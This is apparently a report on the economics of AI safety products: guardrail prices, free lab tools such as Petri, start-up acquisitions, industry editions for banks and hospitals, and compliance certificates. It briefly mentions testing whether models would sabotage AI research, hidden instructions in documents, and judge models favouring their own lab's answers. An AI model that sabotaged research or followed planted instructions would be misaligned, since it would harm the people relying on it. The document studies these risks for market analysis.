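Screening adds modestly to the cost of using a strong model, but with the cheapest model the filter costs more than the answers it checks. A company that has chosen Luna to save money therefore has an incentive to skip screening.

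Companies can pay less. AWS also sells its content check at 7 cents per 1,000 units and its check for prompt attacks at 8 cents. A company that runs both on inputs and only the content check on outputs pays $740. The standard filter costs $450 if it screens only the customer's own words and those make up 200 of the 1,000 input tokens, but it will then miss any instructions hidden in documents the chatbot reads.

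A company can also use an open classifier. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify text according to a policy the developer writes in ordinary language. AWS hosts the smaller one at 7 cents per million input tokens and 20 cents per million output tokens. If the model checks each chat before and after the answer, with a 500-token policy and a 100-token verdict each time, checking the million chats costs about $271. The company has to write the policy and measure the errors itself, which will cost more than the $629 it saves unless the company has staff to spare.

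In December 2024 AWS cut the price of content filters by 80% and of denied topics by 85%, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). Before that, the $900 job would have cost $4,500. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) announced a better version that recognises misspelled variants and supports up to 60 languages. By August 2026 the new version cost the same as the old one. Prices vary by place. *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, on AWS's European site, lists the older filter at about €0.26 per 1,000 units, which would make the bill about €1,550.

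These bills are all far below the $50,000 that false positives cost the airline. A filter with half as many false positives would save the airline $25,000 per million chats, 28 times what AWS charges for the ordinary one. An independent company could therefore charge a lot for a better filter, provided it can prove that the filter is better.

### What the labs sell and what they give away

Few alignment tools appear on the labs' own price lists. OpenAI offers its moderation endpoint, which scores text and images for harm, free within rate limits, and its safeguard models are free to download. Anthropic has released Petri and its companion tool Bloom, which examines one chosen behaviour in depth, as open-source software. Meta has released Llama Guard, a language model trained to label unsafe prompts and answers, and the chipmaker Nvidia has released NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for building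 rules around a chatbot.

The security products that labs promote mostly find faults in other software. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* describes Codex Security, an OpenAI agent that looks for weaknesses in a customer's code, and Anthropic's Claude Code Security, which does similar work. Customers who buy either product are paying for the model's programming skill, not for assurance about the model itself. Paid guardrails come mainly from cloud companies, including Microsoft and Google. Google also trains frontier models, but it sells its filter as a cloud service, like storage or databases.

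Free tools can help sell a model. When OpenAI released an improved moderation endpoint in 2022, it was free for content generated through OpenAI's own service, and OpenAI said it did not support checking other companies' traffic. One customer, Inworld, used it to keep its virtual characters suitable for their audiences, which let it concentrate on making the characters. With the free endpoint, developers had less reason to worry about the cost of building a filter and a small reason to stay with OpenAI. Nvidia presumably has a simpler motive, since every guardrail that runs on a separate model needs more computing.

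A widely used tool can set the standard for everyone else. Anthropic says the UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. If government testers, rival labs and academics all look for the behaviours that Petri measures, Anthropic's idea of what counts as a worrying model spreads with the software. That idea reaches far more people than it would if Anthropic charged for Petri, and outside researchers also find the tool's bugs.

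The third motive is credibility. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit, so that people in the industry and beyond will see the tool's results as "neutral and credible". In doing so, Anthropic comes close to admitting that results from a tool it controls would carry less weight. It had already given away the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, in the same way.

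Giving a tool away can make money for somebody else. When a company runs OpenAI's free safeguard model on Bedrock, AWS gets the $271.

### Where the independent companies went

Start-ups that specialised in these tools could pitch themselves as independent of the labs and able to test and filter any model. Most of the best-known ones sold to large security or networking companies within about a year of each other.

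| Company | Buyer | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Announced August 2024 | Not disclosed |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Completed 22 July 2025 | $634.5 million |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Announced 11 September 2025 | $180 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | Completed in the fourth quarter of 2025 | About $190 million |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced 9 March 2026 | Not disclosed |

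Press estimates of such prices can be unreliable. When Check Point announced the Lakera deal, Calcalist estimated its value at $300 million. SecurityWeek later reported a price of $190 million in net cash, which normally means the price minus the cash Lakera held. Share awards or other payments may explain part of the difference, but anyone who used the early figure to size the market would have overstated the price by more than 50%.

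Protect AI is the most informative of these deals because Palo Alto Networks (2025) had to publish how it valued what it bought. Of the $634.5 million price, it assigned $70 million to technology and $50.5 million to cash. It recorded $515.8 million as goodwill, the part of a price that can't be assigned to a particular asset, and attributed this mainly to Protect AI's staff and the benefits of combining the two companies' products. It recorded nothing for customer relationships. In the same year, Palo Alto Networks bought some security software assets from IBM for $1.14 billion and valued the customers that came with them at $464 million.

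Protect AI had customers, but apparently too few for Palo Alto to value them separately. Palo Alto was buying people and a product it could offer its own 75,000 customers. It also granted $106.5 million in share awards to replace those that Protect AI's staff held, and counted $27.1 million of that in the purchase price. The other $79.4 million pays for work after the deal, so keeping the team cost more than the value Palo Alto assigned to the technology.

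CalypsoAI looks similar. SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025) puts the price at more than four times the funding the start-up had raised, so its investors did well. But F5, which took in $780 million in the previous quarter, said it expected the deal to have no material effect on its revenue.

Acquirers have generally built these products into platforms they already sell. RTTNews' *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI* (2025) reported that Protect AI became part of Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto's AI security product. In CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Q4 2025 Earnings*, Palo Alto's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, credits the purchase with helping start conversations about AI security, which doesn't show how much it added to sales. Beyond the five companies in the table, Cato Networks, SentinelOne and Tenable also bought AI security start-ups. Still,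 Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reports that only 13 of the 426 security deals the publication tracked in 2025 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024.

Goodfire, which works on interpretability, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Irregular, which tests frontier models by having them attack simulated computer networks, announced $80 million in funding in September 2025. Both companies are private and publish no accounts, and their funding, like Safe Superintelligence's, doesn't show what customers pay.

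### A small market beside the models

Gartner (2026), a research firm, estimated in August that companies would spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026 and almost $4.8 billion in 2027. The 2026 total includes $508 million for AI application security, the category closest to guardrails and red-teaming, and $433 million for controlling how employees use AI. Gateways that route requests to models account for $251 million. Almost half the total falls under "other".

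The remaining $275 million is for AI governance platforms, which help a company keep track of its AI systems, policies and legal duties. In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) had forecast that spending on AI governance would reach $492 million in 2026 and pass $1 billion by 2030. In the August forecast, spending doesn't reach $492 million until after 2027. The two estimates may define the market differently, but a change of almost half in six months suggests that nobody has measured it very well.

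Vendors can also cite much larger spending forecasts. In January, Gartner (2026) forecast $51 billion of spending on "AI cybersecurity" in 2026, about 18 times its figure for securing AI. The larger category is far too broad to measure what companies pay to make their models safer.

That January forecast put worldwide spending on AI models at $26.4 billion in 2026. Anthropic alone took in more than $33 billion in the first nine months, so the forecast was either much too low or excluded much of what the labs count as revenue. In July, Gartner (2026) put spending on models and AI platforms together at $64 billion, and spending on securing AI is about 4% of that. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter, which would match the whole year's spending on AI application security in under three days.

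The 4% also suggests that most executives in the WitnessAI survey overestimated when they put risk management and governance at more than a fifth of their AI budget. Gartner's figure leaves out staff and consultants, but these would have to cost several times as much as the software to explain the whole gap.

Companies pay for safety tools, and their spending is growing by more than two-thirds a year. But they buy these tools to protect themselves from leaked data, hijacked agents and embarrassing chatbots. A safety-focused developer that hoped to fund its alignment research by selling such tools would be seeking a share of a market that is small compared with its token sales, against competitors with more salespeople.

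### Why so little of it reaches the labs

One obstacle is that tools become free or cheap features of bigger products. AWS's price cuts are the clearest example, and Promptfoo is another. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) describes how Promptfoo went from an open-source project to a commercial platform. OpenAI then said that automated testing would become a native part of Frontier, its platform for building AI agents. Sellers also can't charge much of a premium for a filter that customers can replace in an afternoon. Mozilla.ai makes switching easier by publishing a single interface through which developers can call guardrails, including AWS's (documented in *Bedrock Guardrails*).

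Gartner expects large vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways by adding AI features or buying specialised products. It sees more room for start-ups in application security and usage control, though it expects bigger companies to buy those start-ups. It also forecasts that spending on application security will grow by 67.5% in 2027, long after free filters became available, so free features haven't ended demand for paid products.

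The limits of the free filters help to explain this. OpenAI's moderation categories are harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. No category covers a leaked passport number, a prompt injection or a promise of a refund the airline doesn't owe. OpenAI gives away protection against content that would embarrass any AI company, and much of that protection benefits the public. The airline has to deal with its own losses, and it will pay to prevent them. A lab can sell it that protection, but a cloud company or security vendor that already handles the airline's data can do so just as well.

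Buyers may also distrust a lab's tests of its own models. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and a lab that writes the test, picks the judge and publishes the score can bias the result in its own favor at each step, even unintentionally. A judge model from the same lab may also share the tested model's blind spots. Moving the code to Meridian solves only part of the problem. Anyone can now inspect and run a test that Anthropic doesn't control, but Anthropic still decides how to test its unreleased models and what to publish. Paid independent auditors are one solution.

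It is hard to say how many sales this distrust costs the labs, since they hardly try to sell such tests. A company choosing among models would have good reason to ignore a safety score sold by one of the contenders, even an honest one. It has less reason to worry about a filter from the same lab, because it can measure the false positives in its own logs. Missed cases are harder to count, so the company might want another supplier's tool to look for them.

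The last obstacle is that companies are wary of buying from a competitor. Spellbook moved much of its model spending after Anthropic began competing with it for lawyers' business. A rival lab has even more reason to be wary, because a serious safety test reveals how its model fails, and few companies would pay a competitor to find that out.

Yet OpenAI has worked with Petri in a collaboration with Anthropic, according to The Decoder. A lab can inspect open-source code and run it on its own machines without sending anything back. The obstacle therefore applies mostly to paid, hosted products, which is another reason for a lab to give its testing tools away. It also affects cloud companies less. AWS's guardrails work with models that run elsewhere, including OpenAI's and Google's, so a customer can buy its filter from one company and its model from another.

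Promptfoo will be a good test of how much it matters who owns a testing tool. OpenAI said that over 25% of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools, and many of those companies presumably build on Claude or Gemini as well as on GPT models. OpenAI has promised to continue the open-source project, so a bank that uses Claude can keep running the free version on its own computers. The paid features are moving into OpenAI's platform, and the bank may have to show OpenAI where its Claude system fails in order to use them.

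## Models packaged for regulated professions

A lab that earns little from separate safety tools can still build safeguards into a model for one industry and charge for the whole product. A model that its developer has trained, adjusted or packaged for one industry or profession is called a vertical model. The main customers are banks, hospitals, law firms and governments. They have more reason than most buyers to pay extra for a safer model, because regulators inspect their work and one bad answer can bring a lawsuit.

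### Training a specialist or packaging a generalist

A developer can build knowledge of a field into a vertical model by training a new model from scratch on text from the field, or by continuing the training of a finished general model on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning). Either method changes the numbers inside the model, so it answers differently even without being given documents.

Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained BloombergGPT (2023) from scratch on 363 billion tokens of news, company filings and transcripts of earnings calls, together with general text. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), which tests how well models apply expert investors' methods, reports that FinBERT, a small model fine-tuned on financial news in 2019, was 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary version at classifying the sentiment of news. But models trained on financial text still trail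 the best general models on complex reasoning.

There is still a case for fine-tuning. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) argues that general models need adapting to handle the complexity of financial language, and cites earlier work in which a carefully tuned model beat much larger ones at one task. Tuning a cheaper model can also save money. At August prices, GPT-5.6 Luna handled a million customer-service chats for almost $14,800 less than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a bank could tune a model as cheap as Luna to sort documents as well as Sol, it would save that much on every million documents of the same length as those chats.

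The other way is to leave the general model unchanged and build software around it. Retrieval finds relevant passages in approved sources and adds them to the prompt. Connectors link the model to outside databases, citations show where each statement came from, access controls limit who can see what, and an audit log records what happened. The developer can put a newer model into the same package on the day it comes out, whereas fine-tuning has to be repeated for each new model. The drawback is that the model has to process the retrieved material with every question, which adds to the token cost.

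### One question from a bank analyst

Anthropic announced one such package, Claude for Financial Services, in July 2025. VentureBeat's *Financial firms get a purpose built Claude* reports that it combined the ordinary enterprise version with higher usage limits, setup help, a library of ready-made prompts, and connectors to financial data companies such as FactSet, PitchBook, S&P Capital IQ and Morningstar.

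Suppose a bank analyst asks whether a supermarket chain's debt has grown faster than that of its three closest competitors. The software first checks who is asking, because the assistant should have access to the same databases and files that the bank lets the analyst open. If another team at the bank is secretly advising the chain on a takeover, the assistant must not find that team's files.

Claude decides what data it needs and requests it through the connectors, perhaps the four companies' debts from S&P Capital IQ and earlier reports from the bank's archive. The software adds the results to the prompt, and Claude calculates the growth rates and writes an answer. PPC Land's *Anthropic unveils comprehensive financial analysis platform with Claude* (2025) describes an audit trail that links every data point to its source so that the analyst can check it.

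The analyst still has to check Claude's conclusions, because a genuine link makes mistakes easier to find but does not prevent them. For example, one database may count leases as debt while another leaves them out, or Claude may take a figure from the wrong year.

That convenience may be worth more than the answer costs to produce. Suppose the finished memo contains 40 figures, and checking each takes five minutes without a link and one minute with it. The links save 160 minutes, or about $267 if the analyst's time costs $100 an hour. If Claude Opus 5.5 needed 20 calls to write the memo, each reading 50,000 tokens and writing 2,000, the tokens would cost $4.80 at November's list price. The links save the bank money because it has to answer for the memo and so needs to check the figures.

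### What the labs sell

Neither of the two biggest sellers publishes a price for its finance or health edition. Banks can buy Anthropic's finance product from its sales staff or, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services*, through Amazon's marketplace, which adds it to an existing bill. Customers with the ordinary enterprise version don't have to switch. In May 2026 Anthropic added ten templates for agents that do jobs such as building pitchbooks (the presentations bankers use to win deals), checking customers' identity files and closing the books at month-end. According to Markets Media's *Anthropic Introduces Agents for Financial Services* (2026), the company promises real work "in days rather than months". The templates are meant to save labour. A customer who connects the databases without Anthropic's help gets the same financial data and the same models.

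OpenAI started with hospitals. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Healthcare with US hospitals* (2026) reports that the product launched in January on GPT-5.2, and names eight early customers, including HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and Memorial Sloan Kettering. OpenAI's launch page advertises "models built for healthcare workflows", but the models it names belong to the GPT-5 family that OpenAI sells to everyone. Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Debuts Suite of Solutions for Healthcare* relays OpenAI's account that it tuned the product's behaviour through several rounds of testing in which physicians tried to make it fail.

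OpenAI tells customers that the price of the health edition starts from that of ChatGPT Enterprise and depends on the hospital's size and needs. A hospital buys a pool of credits that all its staff share for advanced features. If hospitals paid more than other companies of the same size for the same models, the difference would be a fair measure of what the health edition is worth to them, but the contracts are private, so outsiders can't compare prices.

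Anthropic designed Claude for Healthcare for hospitals and other providers. The product relies on existing features of Claude. These include connectors to medical databases, according to *AI Giants Vie for Healthcare Dollars*. Anthropic also sells Claude for Legal, and the menu on its *Financial services* page lists other editions for the public sector and life sciences.

Most of the reported results come from the sellers. In Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Financial Services*, Citi gives three reasons for using Claude on its developer platform, in no stated order of importance: planning and coding ability, a "focus on safety and reliability", and compatibility with its workloads. Another customer quoted there says its own clients always ask about data privacy first, and that it must settle this before discussing capabilities.

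A finance guide from Anthropic cites a 2026 Nvidia survey in which 89% of financial firms reported that AI had raised revenue and lowered costs. Only 61% were using or assessing generative AI, so either much of the benefit came from older kinds of AI or the two percentages cover different groups of firms. For this reason, and because Nvidia sells chips used for AI, the survey is poor evidence for the value of a finance edition of Claude.

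Boston Children's Hospital says it first built its own tool on OpenAI's models, which let it prove the value of the technology and set rules for using it. It then adopted ChatGPT for Healthcare to reach more clinical, research and administrative staff. The hospital was paying, at least in part, to avoid running its own software.

### Tests in finance

BloombergGPT's successors have done badly against general models. *BizFinBench.v2* (2026) tested models in two languages on material from real users of financial services. GPT-5 averaged 61.5%, compared with 35.7% for the best finance model.

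Much of that gap could come from size, because the makers of specialist models usually start from smaller open models. Still, the finance model was 5.6% behind Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size. But the general models Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 did poorly on several tasks that demand precise calculation.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find mistakes in financial documents, a job close to what a compliance department does. It scored them by F1, a percentage that is high only if a model finds most of the mistakes and raises few false alarms. GPT-4o scored 52.33% on errors of general knowledge but only 38.00% on errors of financial reasoning, which take several steps of calculation and a grasp of the rules to find. The general-purpose Qwen3-8B scored 39.99%, and two small finance models, DianJin-R1-7B and Fin-R1, did substantially worse.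 None of these models is accurate enough for a bank to leave the job to it. The paper concludes that the underlying model largely sets the limit on what fine-tuning can achieve, and that training on related tasks such as summarising doesn't help a model find errors.

The gap between general and finance models is narrower on exam questions. *RealFin* (2026) removes necessary information from some questions to test how models respond. General models did best overall and finance models worst, but on the altered English questions from the Chartered Financial Analyst exams, the finance model DianJin-R1-32B scored 88.28%, 1.3 points behind the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

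These results give a bank little reason to train its own general-purpose adviser. Suppose it spends $2 million on fine-tuning and gains five points over the original model. If the next general release is eight points better, the bank has to pay for the training again or use a worse model than its competitors. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a narrow job that doesn't change, such as classifying news.

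### Tests in medicine

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 real cases from online medical communities. Verified physicians had answered each case, and software turned their answers into checklists of about six criteria. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for harmful or false advice. A model's score is the sum of the weights it triggers divided by the highest possible sum, with a floor of zero. For example, if a checklist has three good points worth 10, 6 and 4 and one dangerous error worth −8, a model that makes the first point and the error scores (10 − 8)/20, or 10%.

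GPT-5.2 came first with 39.2%. Baichuan M3, the best medical model, scored 25.6%, ahead of the general models Gemini 3 Pro (18.3%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (17.0%). These results call for some caution because GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, marked the answers. It only had to decide whether each answer met each criterion, which leaves less room for bias than an overall grade would, but OpenAI's lead is large enough to make an independent marker desirable.

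Yan and colleagues also found that 84% of the models did worse on cases that appeared after their training data ended, and that retrieving medical evidence recovered much of the loss. This is a reason to package a model with a library of guidelines, since a hospital can update the library far more cheaply than it can retrain the model. But 35% to 48% of failures came from failing to adapt medical knowledge to the particular patient, which a better library wouldn't fix.

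Specialist training still helps in some areas. In *HIVMedQA* (2025), a test on questions about HIV care, most medically tuned models failed to beat general ones, but Google's MedGemma often came second. The case for specialist models is stronger in medical imaging. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that they often outperformed general models on the types of image they had trained on. They generalised poorly to rare types, for which the paper describes general models as a workable alternative.

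### The dispute over OpenEvidence

The most heated argument concerns OpenEvidence, an assistant that searches the medical literature for doctors and cites its sources. The company says an estimated 40% of US physicians use it. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, compared OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on 500 benchmark questions marked by three AI models. They also did better on 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, where three doctors from a group of 12 marked each answer without knowing which system had written it.

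OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It said the general models had probably seen the benchmark questions in training. It also accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to OpenEvidence to power an in-house medical AI. The lead researcher, Eric Oermann, stands by the results and says his team disclosed the interests that the journal's rules require. Two outside experts told Spichak that the real questions were the most convincing part of the study.

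Within weeks another study had contrary results. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 practising physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions in their own specialties, without knowing which came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8. In comparisons between OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, and called the rest about equal.

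The table shows OpenEvidence's lead over the other three systems, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

| Quality compared | Text only | With citations visible | Questions from HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | +35.7 | +14.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +46.2 | +24.7 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +51.6 | +18.8 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +59.7 | +25.3 |
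| Quality of sources | +38.8 | +59.3 | +27.6 |

OpenEvidence collected the data, paid the physicians and supplied the 620 questions from its own users. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 finished the survey. However, the researchers had no affiliation with the company, fixed their analysis in advance and published the questions and ratings. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred it on accuracy, by 22.6 points compared with 33.8 among account holders.

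Each study took its real questions from the kind of product that won its comparison. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU researchers took theirs from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. Doctors probably ask the two kinds of tool different things, so both results could be right. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

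HealthBench, a set of test questions that OpenAI published, offers the closest to a neutral comparison because both studies used it. General models did better when AI models marked the answers, and OpenEvidence did better when physicians did. The physicians' judgment deserves more weight, since Feng and colleagues also tried AI models as judges and found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. But OpenEvidence had paid the physicians, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since June.

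The table also suggests that citations can help a package beat the model inside a better-known chatbot. When physicians could see the citations, OpenEvidence's lead on ease of checking more than doubled, while its lead on accuracy rose by less than half. Different physicians saw the two versions, only 49 of them with citations, and the citation style may have revealed which product wrote the answer. Still, a doctor who has to justify a prescription benefits from a source she can open, as the bank analyst does.

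### Hippocratic AI

Hippocratic AI, founded in 2023, made safety its main selling point, calling its products "the safest generative AI Agents for healthcare". It sells automated callers that speak to patients for hospitals, for example to arrange an appointment or ask how they are recovering from an operation. Its system, Polaris, combines several models. Contrary Research's *Hippocratic AI* reports that the company also hired doctors and nurses to help make the technology safe.

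Hippocratic AI's safety measures include barring its agents from diagnosing and prescribing. According to its AWS Marketplace listing, the agents are also not for use in hospice care, with mental health disorders or with children under two, and they transfer a call to a human nurse when they recognise worrying symptoms.

Sacra's *Hippocratic AI* reports that hospitals pay $9 per agent-hour, although the AWS listing has no public price and buyers have to negotiate one. The hospital also has to supply nurses for the calls the agent hands over. Suppose a hospital group buys 100,000 ten-minute calls, or 16,667 hours, for $150,000. If agents hand over 3% of calls, and each takes a nurse 15 minutes at $60 an hour, the nurses cost $45,000. If a more cautious agent hands over 10%, they cost $150,000, and the total bill rises from $195,000 to $300,000. Nurses making every call themselves would cost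 about $1 million, so the hospital saves about $700,000 even with the more cautious agent. But the hospital pays for the extra caution, so it will care how well the agent tells serious symptoms from trivial ones.

The price therefore mostly reflects the labour the agent replaces, while safety makes hospitals willing to let a machine phone their patients at all. A premium might show up in Hippocratic AI's marketplace, where licensed clinicians build their own agents. According to Sacra's *Hippocratic AI Agent Marketplace*, clinicians receive 5% of a base rate of about $10 an hour, plus most of anything customers pay above it. Those extra payments would show how much hospitals value a specialist's expertise, but nobody has published them.

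Hippocratic AI has raised $404 million, including $126 million in November 2025, and TrueUp's *Hippocratic AI* lists its valuation at $3.5 billion. Customer demand is harder to judge because, as the company directory Komo (2026) noted in June, detailed revenue figures aren't public. At $9 per agent-hour, $100 million in annual revenue would require 11.1 million agent-hours, equal to about 1,270 agents running around the clock.

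Sacra's *Packaging Versus Platform in Healthcare AI* identifies better and cheaper general models as the main threat to Hippocratic AI. Hospitals can already buy components from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that connect to their patient records, and one with a strong IT department might assemble its own AI callers. Boston Children's did the opposite, adopting OpenAI's packaged product after building its own, but that hardly helps Hippocratic AI, since the hospital still bought from an AI lab.

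### Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha, of Heidelberg, Germany, offered governments and businesses explainable AI, which let users trace what an output was based on, and sovereign AI, which European customers could run under European law and their own control. For a while it was Germany's hope for a domestic rival to OpenAI.

Marchandon, in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*, puts Aleph Alpha's revenue at under €1 million in 2023, the latest year with public accounts. The company stopped trying to build leading models and turned to helping customers use AI. Its co-founder Jonas Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in 2025 and has since left the company.

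In April 2026 Aleph Alpha announced a combination with Cohere, a Canadian developer whose models run inside the customer's own systems. The two signed a definitive agreement in September, subject to regulators' approval. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026), have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. In the investors' newsletter *Aleph Alpha & Cohere*, hightechinvesting cites a Handelsblatt report that Cohere's shareholders will own about 90% of the combined company, and describes the deal as effectively a sale.

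Yet a tenth of a company that investors valued at about $20 billion is worth around $2 billion, a high price for a firm with so little revenue in its last public accounts. A likely explanation is that Cohere was paying for access to Aleph Alpha's customers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that many of them are public bodies in the European Union, and that Aleph Alpha called those relationships a major reason for the merger. The newsletter suggests instead that the split matches the two companies' revenues. Cohere reported $240 million in annual recurring revenue for 2025, so Aleph Alpha would have needed about $27 million, but its later accounts aren't public.

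As part of the deal, the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and had already invested in Aleph Alpha, committed €500 million, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). It will also supply computing power through its cloud business. The investment is clearer evidence of a German retailer's interest in sovereign AI than of demand from ministries and banks.

European customers have reasons to want control over their AI. A model on a customer's own machines would have kept running in June, when Anthropic had to switch off its most powerful models for a time. But Aleph Alpha couldn't sell enough of that protection to pay for models close to the frontier. Mistral, a French company that kept building its own models, raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, says the demand is for AI "powerful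 enough to compete, but secure and governable enough to trust", and Aleph Alpha had concentrated on security and governability.

### Who keeps the customer

The specialists that have grown fastest are application firms, which build a product for one profession and may use other companies' models inside it. Sacra estimates that OpenEvidence's annualised revenue rose from $7.9 million at the end of 2024 to $150 million a year later and $300 million in July 2026. It reports a gross margin of 90%, meaning that the direct costs of providing the service take up a tenth of revenue. If that margin held in July, those costs were about $30 million a year, leaving $270 million for everything else. A lab that supplied every model OpenEvidence used could therefore have earned at most about $30 million a year from it.

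That arithmetic explains why labs want their own industry editions. It doesn't show that doctors pay for accuracy, because OpenEvidence has been free to verified clinicians and has relied mainly on advertising. Doctors use the product because they find it convenient and trust its sources, and advertisers pay to reach them, so trust produces revenue even though no one pays extra for it.

In law, companies such as Harvey and Spellbook likewise put general models inside software that lawyers use. They hold the contract with the law firm, learn how its lawyers work, and can change the model without the lawyers noticing much. Spellbook switched models after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. A lab that enters a profession can therefore lose the application companies there as token customers, and must sell enough directly to the profession to replace that revenue.

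Labs have some advantages over application firms. They get their newest models first and can use them at cost, and many banks have already approved them as suppliers. Application firms can offer whichever lab's model is best at the time, and they have more reason to spend years on one profession's paperwork because they have no other business.

### Who answers for the mistake

Under all of these arrangements, a doctor who accepts a wrong answer has made the decision herself, and she and the hospital that employs her still have to explain it to the patient or a regulator. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence to general models, told Spichak that it would be "crazy" to follow its every recommendation for every patient. Rodman regards such tools as reference works. The researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi sees insufficient evidence that any of them improves patients' outcomes.

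This division of responsibility suits the seller, whose fee doesn't fall when the model errs, but it also limits what the buyer will pay. Suppose a bank finds that one in every 1,000 AI-written memos contains a serious mistake costing $50,000, an expected loss of $50 a memo. The bank will pay for links and logs that help its staff catch these mistakes, but it also has to keep paying the staff.

A lab could offer to cover the loss for an extra $50 a memo. If its memos contained half as many mistakes as the bank expected, it would pay out $25 on average and keep the other $25 as a return on being safer. The bank wouldn't have to verify the lab's error rate, because the lab would pay for the mistakes. In Tsoy's market, where the provider and its customers already know the error rate, shifting the losses to the provider only raises the fee. The offer is more useful when the buyer can't tell a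 careful lab from a careless one, since a careless lab would lose money on it.

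## Compliance as a feature and a surcharge

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft already promise to defend a business customer if a publisher sues it because a model reproduced protected text, and to pay what the customer owes, subject to conditions. This promise, called an indemnity, usually lapses if the customer set out to copy the text or switched off the filters meant to prevent copying. Standard contracts include no similar promise for a wrong figure in a bank's memo, although that is a likelier mistake.

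A large company's lawyers and security staff ask about many things besides the indemnity before they approve a supplier. Labs tend to present their answers as part of safety. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*, a page for enterprise buyers, describes a "safety-first approach to AI" that extends to how the company protects and processes customers' data.

### What a review asks for

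Suppose an American health insurer wants Claude to read medical claims. Its security team starts with a questionnaire, often hundreds of questions long, on topics such as encryption and staff access. Because the seller writes the answers, the team also asks for outside evidence. In the US that usually means a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers how well they worked over several months. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, takes a similar approach to managing AI. A federal agency would also look for authorisation under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services.

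The insurer's lawyers then turn to the contract. US health-privacy law bars the insurer from giving patient data to a supplier that hasn't signed a business associate agreement, which binds the supplier to protect the data. The lawyers may also want audit logs and zero data retention, although zero retention makes misuse harder for the lab to detect.

| Item | What it establishes | What it leaves open about the model |
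|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | How the seller describes its own security | How often the model misreads a claim |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm examined the seller's security controls | Whether the model's answers are right |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The seller has a working system for managing information security | Whether hidden instructions can hijack the model |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The seller has a working system for managing AI risks | How large the remaining risks are |
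| FedRAMP authorisation | The cloud service meets federal security requirements | Whether the model is good enough for an agency's work |
| Business associate agreement | The seller accepts legal duties over patient data | Whether the model gives sound medical advice |
| Zero data retention | The seller promises not to store inputs and outputs | What the model does with the data while answering |
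| Audit logs | Who used the model, and when | Whether anybody will notice its mistakes |
| Copyright indemnity | The seller will pay for certain lawsuits | How often the model copies protected text |

Among compliance certificates, ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to covering safety. A company earns it by showing that it assesses how its AI affects people, makes named staff responsible and corrects the problems it finds. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a lab with an unreliable model could pass if it managed the unreliability in an orderly way. Each certificate also has a limited scope, so one that covers a company's cloud service may not cover its newest agent.

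Even if the insurer collected all nine items, it would still have to test Claude on the insurance claims it handles to learn how often the model gets them wrong.

### The price of staying in one place

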